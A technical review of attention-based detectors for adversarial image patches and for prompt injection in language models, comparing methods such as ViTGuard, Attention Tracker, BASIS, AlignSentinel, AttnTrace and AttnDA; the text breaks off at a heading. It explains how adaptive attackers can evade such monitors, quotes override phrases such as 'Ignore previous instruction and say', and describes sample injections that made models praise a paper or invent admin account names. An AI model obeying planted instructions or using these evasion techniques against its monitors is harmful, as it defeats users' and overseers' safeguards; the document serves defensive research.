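An attacker can make some changes that an attention-based detector can't detect, because changing the values in a layer alters its output but not its attention weights. Suppose two squares have values of 0 and 2 and a weight of 0.5 each, so the output is 1. If the attacker raises the second value to 10, the output rises to 5 but the attention map stays the same.

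In a real network the attacker can't change the values so freely, because one token vector produces the query, the key and the value. But in a base-size vision transformer, the token's vector has 768 entries, while a single head's query and key have 64 each. The vector can therefore change in at least 768 − 128 = 640 independent directions without affecting that head's attention weights. This is no longer guaranteed if the detector reads all 12 heads, because their queries and keys together have more entries than the token's vector. The altered content can also change the attention in later layers.

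Ordinary attacks already seem to use this freedom, since Lovisotto and colleagues' ordinary patches worked mainly through the values. An attacker who must keep the attention map looking normal may therefore lose little effectiveness. A detector that reads only attention weights is probably closer to the first row of the opening table than to the last.

Some detectors try to create a conflict between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection by checking whether the explanation fits the answer. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, built a classifier that compares parts of an image with a set of learned prototypes, each of which has a picture. If an attacker makes the classifier label a horse as a ship, the most active prototype will typically have a picture of a ship. A second network compares this picture with the input and flags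 the input if the two seem to show different classes. A more successful attack on the classifier should make the mismatch more obvious.

An attacker who knows the design could try to fool the second network too, by changing the image so that the horse and the ship also look like a match. Nakka and Salzmann report better detection than earlier methods on standard attacks such as FGSM and CW, but these attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to get past such a comparison. Carlini and Wagner found that adding a second network made attacks only slightly harder, though the detectors they tested had no prototype to compare with the image. *Attention Masks Help Adversarial Attacks to Bypass Safety Detectors* (Shi, 2024) used masks from explanation methods to guide an attack on small image classifiers, but measured similarity to the clean image instead of testing a real safety monitor.

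### Patches that don't seek attention

The two patch attacks in Sun and colleagues' tests, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, are both designed to draw the network's attention to the patch. This increases the signal that an attention-based detector uses, which helps explain why ViTGuard's attention detector did so well against both on a standard vision transformer. An attacker who knew about the detector could start by dropping this aim. The attack might be only slightly less effective, since Lovisotto and colleagues' ordinary patch fooled a similar network on most images without targeting attention.

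This would also be a problem for ARMRO, the defence that masks suspicious squares. Sun and colleagues' version masks the five squares with the most attention, while the attacks alter four. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, between 3.9% and 9.8% of attacks still fooled the classifier, compared with under 1% for ViTGuard. But an attacker who knew the rule could use a patch that covers six squares, or one that works mainly through the values and doesn't rank among the top five for attention.

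STRAP-ViT, the patch defence that alters unusual tokens, chooses its operations at random. An informed attacker may also get past this defence, by designing a patch that works on average over those operations. PatchCensor's certified masking doesn't depend on unpredictability.

### Steering attention with a faint change

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) showed in *Corrupting Attention* that an attacker can steer attention without a visible patch. They attacked object detectors, which find and label things in a picture. These included DETR-R50, a version of the DETR model that Lovisotto and colleagues had attacked with patches, and DINO-Swin-L, which is unrelated to the DINOv2 network mentioned earlier. In DINO-Swin-L, each position takes information from a few sampled points instead of the whole image.

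The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attack searched only for changes that pushed the attention at the objects' positions towards a chosen pattern, without using the boxes and labels that the model produced. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), out of 100, on 5,000 photographs.

| | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
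| No attack | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Attention evened out | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Order of attention reversed | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved to the least-attended place | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Attention shuffled | 2.58 | 9.22 |

Attacks made for a different model did less damage but still worked well. Changes made for DETR-R50 lowered the score of a smaller version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.19, and changes made for that version lowered DETR-R50's score from 42.1 to 12.35.

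All these figures measure failures to find objects. Neither model checks images for tampering, so the study doesn't test whether the attack could evade a tampering detector, and it has no false positive rate. The attack also wasn't designed to keep the attention map looking normal. In the researchers' examples, it flattened the map across the image, which a tampering detector might easily detect. An attacker who had to keep the map looking normal would have to do damage some other way, for instance through the attention value vectors.

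Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. Their random-noise test rules out the size of the change as the explanation, but the altered pixels also affect everything else the network computes from them, including the value vectors. One could separate these effects by running the model on an attacked image with the attention weights from the clean image. If the model found the objects again, the weights were responsible.

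The study also found that the attack was much weaker when it targeted the attention weights directly instead of the scores that enter the softmax. On DETR-R50, evening out the attention through the weights left an mAP of 7.96, compared with 0.97 through the scores. Lovisotto and colleagues had also found that patch attacks worked better when they targeted the scores. An attempt to control an attention map through its weights may therefore fail even if the defence is weak.

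### ViTGuard against an attacker who knows it

Sun and colleagues tested ViTGuard against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, the autoencoder that rebuilds the image, and the design of both detectors. They adapted CW, the attack that searches for a small change, to search for one that also gives the altered image and its rebuilt copy similar attention maps and similar class-token states in every layer. The first three rows of the table are their results for the combined detector. The last two are calculated from those three, assuming every figure is a share of the same images.

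| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled, no detector | 55.8% | 42.4% |
| Fooled and undetected, 1% false positive rate | 24.3% | 11.6% |
| Fooled and undetected, 5% false positive rate | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Successful attacks caught, 1% false positive rate | 56% | 73% |
| Successful attacks caught, 5% false positive rate | 88% | 87% |

The ViTGuard paper concludes that the adaptive attacks "fail to compromise ViTGuard". But much of the protection in these figures comes from the adaptive attack failing to fool the classifier. The ordinary CW attack left the classifiers with less than 0.3% accuracy on both collections, while the adaptive version fooled them on only about half of the images.

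The detector also caught a smaller share of the adaptive attacks that did fool the classifier. At a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-100, it caught only about 56% of them, compared with 93.5% of ordinary CW attacks on the network with 16-pixel squares and 97.0% on the one with 32-pixel squares. A stronger attack that fooled the classifier on every image and was caught at the same rate would go undetected about 44% of the time.

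The Tiny-ImageNet result is even harder to interpret. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector missed 10 to 13% of ordinary CW attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded on 11.6% of images, so knowing the detector gave the attacker almost no advantage. An attacker who knows the detector can always fall back on the ordinary attack, and could also choose the better of the two attacks for each image.

One explanation is that the two aims conflict. Similar class-token states in the last layer usually lead to the same classification, so the rebuilt copy has to be misclassified too. The attacker therefore needs a change that still works after the autoencoder has replaced half of the squares with clean-looking ones. This is probably harder than keeping the attention map ordinary, but it isn't impossible, because half of the attacker's change remains in the rebuilt copy.

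The other explanation is that the attack was weak. Sun and colleagues tuned the weight of each of the two added aims with the other switched off, and didn't search for the best combination. They compared attention maps after the softmax, which worked less well for Jayasundara and colleagues than comparing the scores before it. Their ordinary CW attack ran for only 30 steps, and if the adaptive attack did too, that may have been too few to satisfy three aims at once. These figures can't show which explanation is right. An independent team would have to try to break the detector.

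### Do random masks stop the attacker?

Sun and colleagues also argue that random masking hinders the attack because the attacker doesn't know which masked copy the detector will build. With 98 of 196 squares hidden, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible masks.

However, the attacker doesn't need to predict the mask, because a change that keeps the score low for most masks is enough. The attacker can look for one by averaging over a random sample of masks. Suppose the attacker is deciding whether to make a pixel brighter. The result is +3 for half of the masks and −1 for the other half, so the true average is +1 and brighter is better. With one mask, the attacker makes the wrong choice half the time. Averaging over 25 masks reduces this to less than 1% of the time. This takes 25 times as much computation, which might be acceptable for an attacker who only needs to prepare one image.

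Sun and colleagues don't mention averaging over masks when they describe their attack, so the random masks may have stopped this attack without offering much protection against a better one.

Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with a detector that randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answers varied. The randomness at first looked like a good defence, because the detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attack with full knowledge of it. They traced the failure to their own mathematical objective, whose values varied too much in size for the search to work well. After abandoning that approach, they eventually defeated this detector and the other nine.

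Randomness can even help an attacker who is able to submit the same image more than once. If an image has a 10% chance of passing and the detector draws a new mask each time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A defender who keeps track of rejections should be suspicious after nine in a row.

### How much would a real attacker know?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, dispute that an attacker with full knowledge is the right test. They argue that this standard requires nearly perfect defences while letting researchers assume almost anything about attackers. An attacker who can copy a company's model and query it without limit has usually already broken into other parts of the system. In practice, attackers have to gather information first, and the company can notice them doing it.

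The main example is a published attack on a model meant to detect suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker, a staff member, makes extra requests to hide the one that matters. When the attacker had complete knowledge of the access records, all of the extra requests went undetected. With partial knowledge, only 25% did, and even partial knowledge meant knowing far more than a doctor could observe in a week.

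This is a fair criticism of tests that assume an attacker knows more than a real one could learn. A detector that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still be useful if it forces attackers to make larger changes or more queries. But many attention-based detectors are harder to keep secret than a hospital's internal software. Sun and colleagues downloaded their vision transformers from a public website and trained only the final classification layer, so anyone could obtain the layers that compute the attention maps. They also planned to publish the autoencoders.

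## How does attention give away an instruction planted in text?

When a language model follows an instruction planted in an email or a web page, some of its attention heads shift weight from the user's instruction to the planted one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. They noticed it in Llama3-8B when they plotted each head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction. On ordinary inputs, this attention was high in certain heads, mainly in the early and middle layers. It was much lower in those heads when the data contained an attack.

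Hung and colleagues added up the attention weight on the user's instruction over all heads, and the total was lower for kinds of attack that worked more often. The simplest kind adds a new instruction to the data. Others first insert line breaks, tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or fake a finished answer so that the original task looks complete, and a combined attack uses all three tricks. The comparison is between kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether a particular attack is more likely to work when more attention shifts away from the user's instruction.

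### The focus score

Attention Tracker, the detector that Hung and colleagues built on this effect, reduces the weights to a focus score. Let A(I) be the total weight that the last token gives to the user's instruction in one head, and A(D) the total weight it gives to the data. For each of a few selected heads, the detector's published code computes the same ratio that Kawasaki and Lee use,

A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

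and then averages over those heads. Suppose that on a clean input a head gives 0.30 to the instruction, 0.10 to the data and the other 0.60 to formatting tokens. The score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If a planted instruction changes the first two weights to 0.08 and 0.32, the score drops to 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. Low scores are the suspicious ones here, and the detector rejects an input that falls below its threshold.

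The paper instead defines the focus score as the average of A(I) alone, which also drops in this example, from 0.30 to 0.08. When an attention sink takes more of the weight, A(I) can fall while the ratio stays the same. But the ratio is unstable in heads that give little weight to the instruction and data. If a head gives 0.996 of its weight to formatting tokens, moving 0.002 from the instruction to the data changes the ratio by 0.5.

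### Choosing the heads

Most heads don't show a clear distraction effect, so the detector has to find the ones that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and gave the model the instruction to say a certain word. For the attacked versions, they added "Ignore previous instruction and say" and another word to each sentence. They then computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of A(I) in each head, for the clean and the attacked sentences separately, and kept the head if

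(μ_clean − kσ_clean) − (μ_attacked + kσ_attacked) > 0

The number k sets how wide the gap between the two groups has to be. For example, a head might have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04 on clean inputs, and a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on attacked ones. With k = 4, the left side is (0.60 − 0.16) − (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.04, so the head is kept. If the clean standard deviation were 0.10, the left side would be −0.20 and the head would be dropped, even though the means are the same.

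The table shows how the choice of k affected detection with Llama3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, on a public collection of attacks from the company deepset.

| Margin k | AUROC | Approximate number of heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.821 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0.825 | 440 |
| 2 | 0.906 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.869 | 1 |

About 20 heads did practically as well as three, but a single head did much worse.

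Hung and colleagues tested the detector with k = 4 on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with two separately trained text classifiers, Protect AI's detector and Meta's Prompt-Guard, and with two methods that prompt a language model. In one method, the model is prompted to say whether the text is safe. In the other, it is told to repeat a known word while ignoring the text, and a failure is treated as a sign of attack. The table gives AUROC, as a range where the result depended on the model.

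| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Protect AI | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Prompt-Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Asking whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Known word | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

These results are excellent for a method that needs 60 sentences and no training. But the deepset collection contains no user instructions, so the researchers supplied one, "Say xxxxxx", which is very similar to the instruction they had used to select the heads. They also tried 13 other sentences in its place with a small Qwen2 model. AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.98, and was 0.967 for the meaningless string "asfdsasd".

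A planted instruction can't conflict with a meaningless string, so on this collection the detector seems to respond mostly to text that reads like an instruction, whether or not it contradicts what the user wanted.

### Harmless instructions

That is a problem because ordinary documents often contain instructions. A writing assistant might call a grammar checker that returns "use active voice for clarity", which is what the user needs. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with an instruction that fits it, and those with no relevant instruction.

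The AlignSentinel detector uses every attention head. Attention Tracker reads only the last token's row of the attention matrix, whereas AlignSentinel measures how much each token of the suspicious text attends to each token of the instruction that should take priority. That instruction is the user's request when the suspicious text is a tool's output, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when it is a user's message. Conflicting text tended to attend less to the priority instruction than the other two classes of text did.

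Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of tokens has 1,152 attention weights. A tool output of 100 tokens and a request of 20 tokens make 2,000 such pairs. Jia and colleagues tried two ways to combine the weights. One version averages them across all pairs and gives the 1,152 averages to a small neural network. The other passes each pair's weights through the first layers of the small network and then averages the results.

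The order matters because averaging first can hide a peak. Suppose a head gives one of ten pairs a weight of 0.5 and the rest 0 in one text, and gives all ten pairs 0.05 in another. Both texts average 0.05. If the network first subtracts 0.1 from each weight and replaces negative results with 0, the averages become 0.04 and 0, and the texts are easy to tell apart. The version that averages last was generally more accurate.

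Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples for 80 imaginary assistants, ten in each of eight areas such as coding and shopping. In each area, they trained the detector on eight assistants and tested it on the other two. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates across the eight areas with Qwen3-8B, counting only conflicting instructions as attacks.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
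|---|---|---|
| Attack in a tool's output, AlignSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Attack in a tool's output, Attention Tracker | 1–15% | 1–49% |
| Attack in the user's message, AlignSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Attack in the user's message, Attention Tracker | 0–2% | 49–95% |

AlignSentinel had a big advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same kind of synthetic text it was tested on. Attention Tracker's errors in the last row also look like the result of a badly placed threshold. It hardly ever raised an alarm, and without an AUROC we can't tell whether a different threshold would have helped.

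The AlignSentinel figures are inconsistent. For attacks in tool output with Qwen3-8B, the paper separately reports that the version that averages first has 2% false positives and 4% false negatives, averaged over the eight areas. Those averages are impossible if every area is at 1% or below. The difference is small compared with Attention Tracker's errors, but the near-perfect figures need checking.

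The third class accounts for only part of the improvement. Jia and colleagues also trained a version with two classes, conflicting or not. It did worse than the three-class version but better than the other detectors, so much of the gain probably comes from training on all the heads. Most of the remaining mistakes were confusions between a harmless instruction and no instruction, which do no damage if the detector lets both through.

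### An attack can be present and still fail

The model may ignore even an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, attacked Qwen3-8B 500 times while it classified the sentiment of short texts. When the prompt only described the task, 322 of the attacks failed. When the prompt also marked where the data began and ended, repeated the task after it, and warned the model to ignore commands inside it, all 500 failed. With this fuller prompt, a detector that rejects every attacked input would have blocked 500 inputs that the model could handle correctly.

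BASIS tries to reject only the attacks that would work. It computes the ratio A(I)/(A(I) + A(D)) in every head and gives the ratios to two probes. Each probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the ratios into a probability. A penalty in training sets many weights to zero. The presence probe learns to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The success probe trains only on attacked inputs, labelled by whether the model followed the planted instruction. If an input gets 0.98 for presence and 0.10 for success, BASIS lets it through. If it gets 0.98 and 0.80, and both scores are above their thresholds, BASIS rejects it before the model writes an answer.

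With the bare prompt in the sentiment test, BASIS rejected 12.4% of the failed attacks, while Attention Tracker rejected all of them. But 1.6% of the 500 attacks both passed BASIS and succeeded. Across six models and four tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful attacks on average and rejected 18.4% of failed ones. Translation was the hardest task, with 30.7% of failed attacks rejected, perhaps because a model that has to reproduce all of a text can't skip the planted part.

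The presence probe separated clean from attacked inputs perfectly on all six models, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attack, the failed one gets the higher presence score about three times in ten. The success probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the same task.

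The two probes also relied on different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about ten heads per task, while the success probe typically used 100 to 300. In Mistral-Nemo, on a summarising task, the presence probe used seven heads, mostly in early layers, and the success probe used 149, mostly in middle and late layers. A planted instruction seems to leave a simple trace in the early layers, while whether the model obeys it depends on much more of the later processing.

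It's less clear that the defence needs two probes, because a single probe trained on all inputs to predict success reached 0.949. The exact formula also hardly mattered. When Qin and colleagues replaced the ratio with A(I) alone, A(D) alone, their difference and other combinations on one task, AUROC for success stayed between 0.947 and 0.953. The training labels mattered much more, because the same attention weights contain information about both presence and success.

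The attacks in these tests were also unusually easy to spot. Each was an instruction, placed after the data, to respond with only a fixed string, such as "haha pwned!" or a line from a film. This makes an attack's success easy to measure, but it also helps explain the perfect score for detecting whether an attack was present, which Attention Tracker matched on all six models.

### Five internal signals on the same attacks

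The methods differ more clearly on harder attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five ways of reading a model's internal state on two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They hid attacks in material such as support tickets, server logs and configuration files. Each model received 2,000 attacks, and other language models judged whether its responses did what the attacker wanted. By that standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

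Attention Tracker was the only one of the five to use attention weights. Its score was one minus the ratio in the published code, averaged over 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. The other four were:

- PIShield, a linear classifier that reads the last token's state and learns to separate clean from attacked inputs.
- J-Lens, which translates internal states into words the model might be about to use. A classifier then looks for words such as "fake" and "injection".
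- A role probe, which measures how closely the planted text resembles a system message inside the model.
- An exposure probe, trained on the states of AI agents to recognise whether a tool has just returned an attack.

The table gives AUROC for successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same 1,000 clean inputs.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
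|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Of the five detectors, Attention Tracker was the best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was the best at detecting failed ones. When an attack on Qwen succeeded, the untrusted text received on average 81% of the selected heads' combined weight on the task and the text, compared with 48% when the attack failed.

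Gupta and Tembey explain this as a difference between recognition and influence. PIShield and J-Lens look for signs that the model has recognised an attack, and an attack that is easy to recognise is also easy to refuse. One failed attack in their collection followed some meeting notes with a demand to ignore all rules and reveal the hidden system prompt. Qwen refused and offered to summarise the meeting. A successful attack placed an "internal note" in a support ticket about travel expenses. The note asked for administrator addresses and default account names, and Qwen made some up. Attention weights come closer to measuring influence, because the last token's attention is one of the main routes by which planted text can affect the answer.

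For a defender who mostly wants to stop harm, Attention Tracker is the better choice on these results. Its overall AUROC was only 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, well below PIShield's 0.935 on Gemma, but overall AUROC depends on the share of attacks that worked. On Qwen, 40% of the attacks worked. If 90% had, and Attention Tracker's results on successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, its overall AUROC would have been 0.92.

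The BASIS results seem to contradict this, because there Attention Tracker ranked every attacked input, including the many where the attack failed, above every clean one. This is probably because of the kinds of attacks and texts used. A blunt demand for a fixed string at the end of a short text can draw the attention of the selected heads even if the model then ignores it, while a sentence buried in a server log may not draw much attention unless the model is going to act on it. The focus score measures how far the attention of certain heads has shifted from the instruction to the data, and how closely that shift tracks success depends on the heads and the attacks.

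Gupta and Tembey also compared each group of attacks only with clean inputs, so their figures don't measure how well Attention Tracker could tell a successful attack from a failed one. Qin and colleagues' scores of 0.707 and 0.953 do measure this for their own probes. These results suggest that a defender who wants to predict success should train on examples of successful attacks.

Successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and source, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers also replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that ended in an extra sentence telling the model to treat the planted instruction as "the controlling request". This sentence might attract attention by itself. It can't be the main explanation on Qwen, because only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were replacements. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks were replacements,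 yet the gap was almost the same on both models (0.26 and 0.25).

The results have further limits. Both models are fairly small, every input had the same format with the task and the external content clearly labelled, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods to fit that format. Qwen3.6 also has ordinary attention in only ten of its layers, so a detector that reads attention weights has fewer layers to use than in older models. No one ran the attacks with the selected heads held at their clean weights, so the shift in attention might accompany the failure without causing it.

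### Finding the passage responsible

None of these detectors identifies which sentence caused the problem, which matters when the input is a 50-page report. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a bad answer to find the text responsible. It splits the input into passages, for example of 100 words, and feeds the input and the answer through a model together. For each token in a passage, it averages the attention weight from the answer's tokens across all heads and layers.

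AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging only its five highest token weights, because a few tokens, such as full stops, receive most of the weight and the rest add noise. Suppose that in a planted passage of 100 tokens, five tokens get 0.02 each and the others 0.0001, while every token in a harmless passage gets 0.0012. Averaging over all tokens gives the planted passage 0.0011 and the harmless one 0.0012, so the harmless passage ranks first. Averaging the top five gives 0.02 and 0.0012, so the planted passage ranks first.

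Attackers can also plant the same instruction several times, so that softmax divides the attention among the copies. If m tokens have identical keys, none of them can get more than 1/m of the weight, so five copies can each look less important than a single copy would. To counter this, AttnTrace draws 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, scores the passages in each selection, and averages the results. Each selection contains, on average, only two of the five copies.

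The table compares methods on questions about texts of roughly 11,000 words, in which Wang and colleagues planted an instruction five times. Each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of the passages it named that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all planted passages that it found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
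| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

The recall of 0.81 is about as high as it could be, because a planted instruction can straddle two passages, so there were about six passages to find and only five guesses. TracLLM takes so long because it tests many combinations of passages to see how they affect the probability of the answer. Testing each passage alone doesn't use attention weights, and it did as well as TracLLM in a fifth of AttnTrace's time. AttnTrace had a clearer advantage when the attacker planted false facts instead of instructions. On one such collection, its precision was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM and 0.77 for testing passages alone.

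Wang and colleagues also tested whether the passages affected the model's answers by removing the five that ranked highest and running the model again. With three planted copies, six kinds of attack had succeeded between 57% and 86% of the time. After the removal, none succeeded more than 3% of the time, so the answers depended on the removed text. The removal also took out some harmless text, since about three in ten of the selected passages contained nothing planted.

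The method works even when the defender can't see the attention of the model that gave the answer. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. They then gave the paper and the review to Llama-3.1-8B and used its attention weights. These weights show which passages Llama connects with the review, not what GPT-4o-mini attended to, but the passage with the hidden instruction still ranked first. The computation took 36 seconds for 18,350 words.

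AttnTrace always returns five passages, even for a clean document, so detecting an attack requires a separate method. But it can shorten the text that a detector has to process. On the long texts, Wang and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on the whole input and then on only the three highest-ranked passages. For a plain attack of the form "When the query is [query], output [incorrect answer]", AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95. The share of missed attacks fell from 64% to 21%, and false alarms fell from 13% to 6%. For attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions, AUROC was already 1.0 on the whole input.

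All of the missed attacks had succeeded, so a model can follow a planted instruction without much change in the focus score. The plain attack supplies an answer to the user's question, and the model can probably use that answer while still attending to the question. Hung and colleagues also selected their attention heads using sentences containing "Ignore previous instruction", which may be why attacks with similar wording were much easier to catch.

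## Do text detectors hold up on new data and against attackers who know them?

Attention Tracker is almost perfect on short prompts but much worse when an AI agent reads long documents. Across five language models, Kawasaki and Lee measured an average AUROC of 0.97 on the deepset collection but only 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo, where the planted instructions are inside long tool outputs from a simulated bank or workplace chat. Nobody had designed these attacks to evade the detector, so the drop comes from the change of setting.

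### Why long tool outputs are harder

The focus score is the instruction's share of the combined attention to the instruction and the data. A longer document tends to lower this share even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the user's instruction has 20 tokens, and a head gives each of them ten times as much weight as an ordinary data token. Suppose also that an attacker inserts 30 tokens that each get as much weight as an instruction token.

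| Length of the data | Focus score, clean | Focus score, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 0.870 | 0.377 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| 2,500 tokens | 0.074 | 0.067 |

The attack cuts the short text's score by more than half but barely changes the scores of the long ones. The clean document of 2,500 tokens scores lower than the attacked document of 1,500, so no threshold can separate clean from attacked documents if their lengths vary this much.

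Kawasaki and Lee found a similar overlap when they plotted Llama-3-8B's focus scores against input length. Clean prompts scored clearly higher than attacked ones on deepset, but the two groups' scores largely overlapped on AgentDojo, where inputs were much longer.

Some heads focus more on the user's instruction when an input contains an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, 41.7% of the heads did so on AgentDojo inputs. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls under attack, so it discards these heads, however informative they are. Its AUROC for this model was 0.44 even when Kawasaki and Lee used AgentDojo examples to select the heads. The 41.7% is approximate, because about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when the researchers resampled the training data.

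It isn't clear why these heads behave this way, but the model may attend again to the user's request when it reads a conflicting one. Qin and colleagues, who built the BASIS detector, also allow for heads whose attention shifts towards the instruction during an attack. But on their shorter texts, the probe that detected attacks in Qwen3-8B relied mostly on heads that shifted towards the data.

### Giving each head its own weight

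Kawasaki and Lee's own detector, AttnDA, uses all the heads and lets each count in either direction. It multiplies each head's focus score by

w = (μ_attacked − μ_clean) / (σ²_attacked + σ²_clean)

and adds up the results. Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that head's focus score on attacked or clean training examples. (A small correction stops the weight from becoming enormous when a head's score hardly varies.) A high total is suspicious.

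Suppose one head's average focus falls from 0.60 on clean inputs to 0.40 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. Its weight is −0.20/0.02 = −10. A second head's average focus rises from 0.30 to 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, so its weight is 0.10/0.005 = 20. The weighted sum is −6 + 6 = 0 for a typical clean input and −4 + 8 = 4 for a typical attacked one. A plain average of the two focus scores would fall only from 0.45 to 0.40, because the two changes partly cancel.

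The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers fitted the detector to the same kind of artificial sentences that Hung and colleagues used to select heads for Attention Tracker. "Same data" means they fitted it to other examples from the collection they tested it on.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same data | AttnDA, same data |
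|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA works well on AgentDojo only when it is fitted to examples from AgentDojo. When fitted to synthetic sentences or to any of the other three collections, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, the weights it learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those it learned from the other data, compared with 0.80 between weights fitted to two random resamples of AgentDojo. Different heads seem to carry the signal in agent tasks, so a defender can't find them by studying short prompts more carefully.

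A more complex version of AttnDA also accounted for how the heads vary together. Trained on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B, it scored 0.92 there but 0.41 on InjecAgent, another collection of attacks on agents that use tools. The simpler version scored 0.88 and 0.84. The 336 heads form more than 50,000 pairs, and a few dozen examples are far too few to learn how all the heads vary together.

### How far to trust these numbers

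The AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples, which Kawasaki and Lee split between training and testing. If half of the 51 were attacks and all 51 were used for testing, a detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of tests. Attention Tracker's lowest score with heads selected on synthetic sentences, 0.39 on Qwen2-1.5B, is therefore compatible with guessing. The small sample may also explain why its score on Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when the researchers selected the heads on AgentDojo instead.

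AttnDA's 0.94 is more reliable. Resampling the test cases gave a range of 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. But this range doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples, and a larger test could still change the result.

The other two agent collections have weaknesses too. InjecAgent provided 992 attacked inputs but only 16 clean ones. LLMail-Inject comes from a competition to attack an email assistant and contains no clean emails, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini remove the planted text from each attack. The clean version is usually shorter than the attacked one, and sometimes only a word or two long. As the earlier table shows, shorter texts get higher focus scores anyway, so Attention Tracker's 0.89 may partly reflect length.

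Attention-based detectors transferred to new data better than a classifier the researchers trained on the model's internal state at the last token. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 on AgentDojo after training there, but averaged only 0.58 when trained on one collection and tested on another. In the same tests, Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 and AttnDA 0.79. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that internal states contain more detail about particular inputs, such as keywords, which a classifier can learn by mistake. Gupta and Tembey cite related work in which such classifiers learned to recognise the dataset and then did much worse on one they hadn't seen.

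New wording seems to be a smaller problem than a new setting. Qin and colleagues trained the BASIS presence probe on one type of attack at a time and tested it on all six types. AUROC was 1.000 for every pair of training and test attack types, in each of four combinations of task and prompt. The tasks and the source of the texts stayed the same between training and testing.

Detectors that don't analyze attention can also fail on long inputs. Wang and colleagues, who built AttnTrace to find the passages behind a bad answer, tested DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned to detect planted instructions. DataSentinel flagged every clean long text. Its developers hadn't trained it on long inputs, and its false positive rate fell to 6% when it received only the three passages AttnTrace ranked highest.

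### A perfect ranking that misses most attacks

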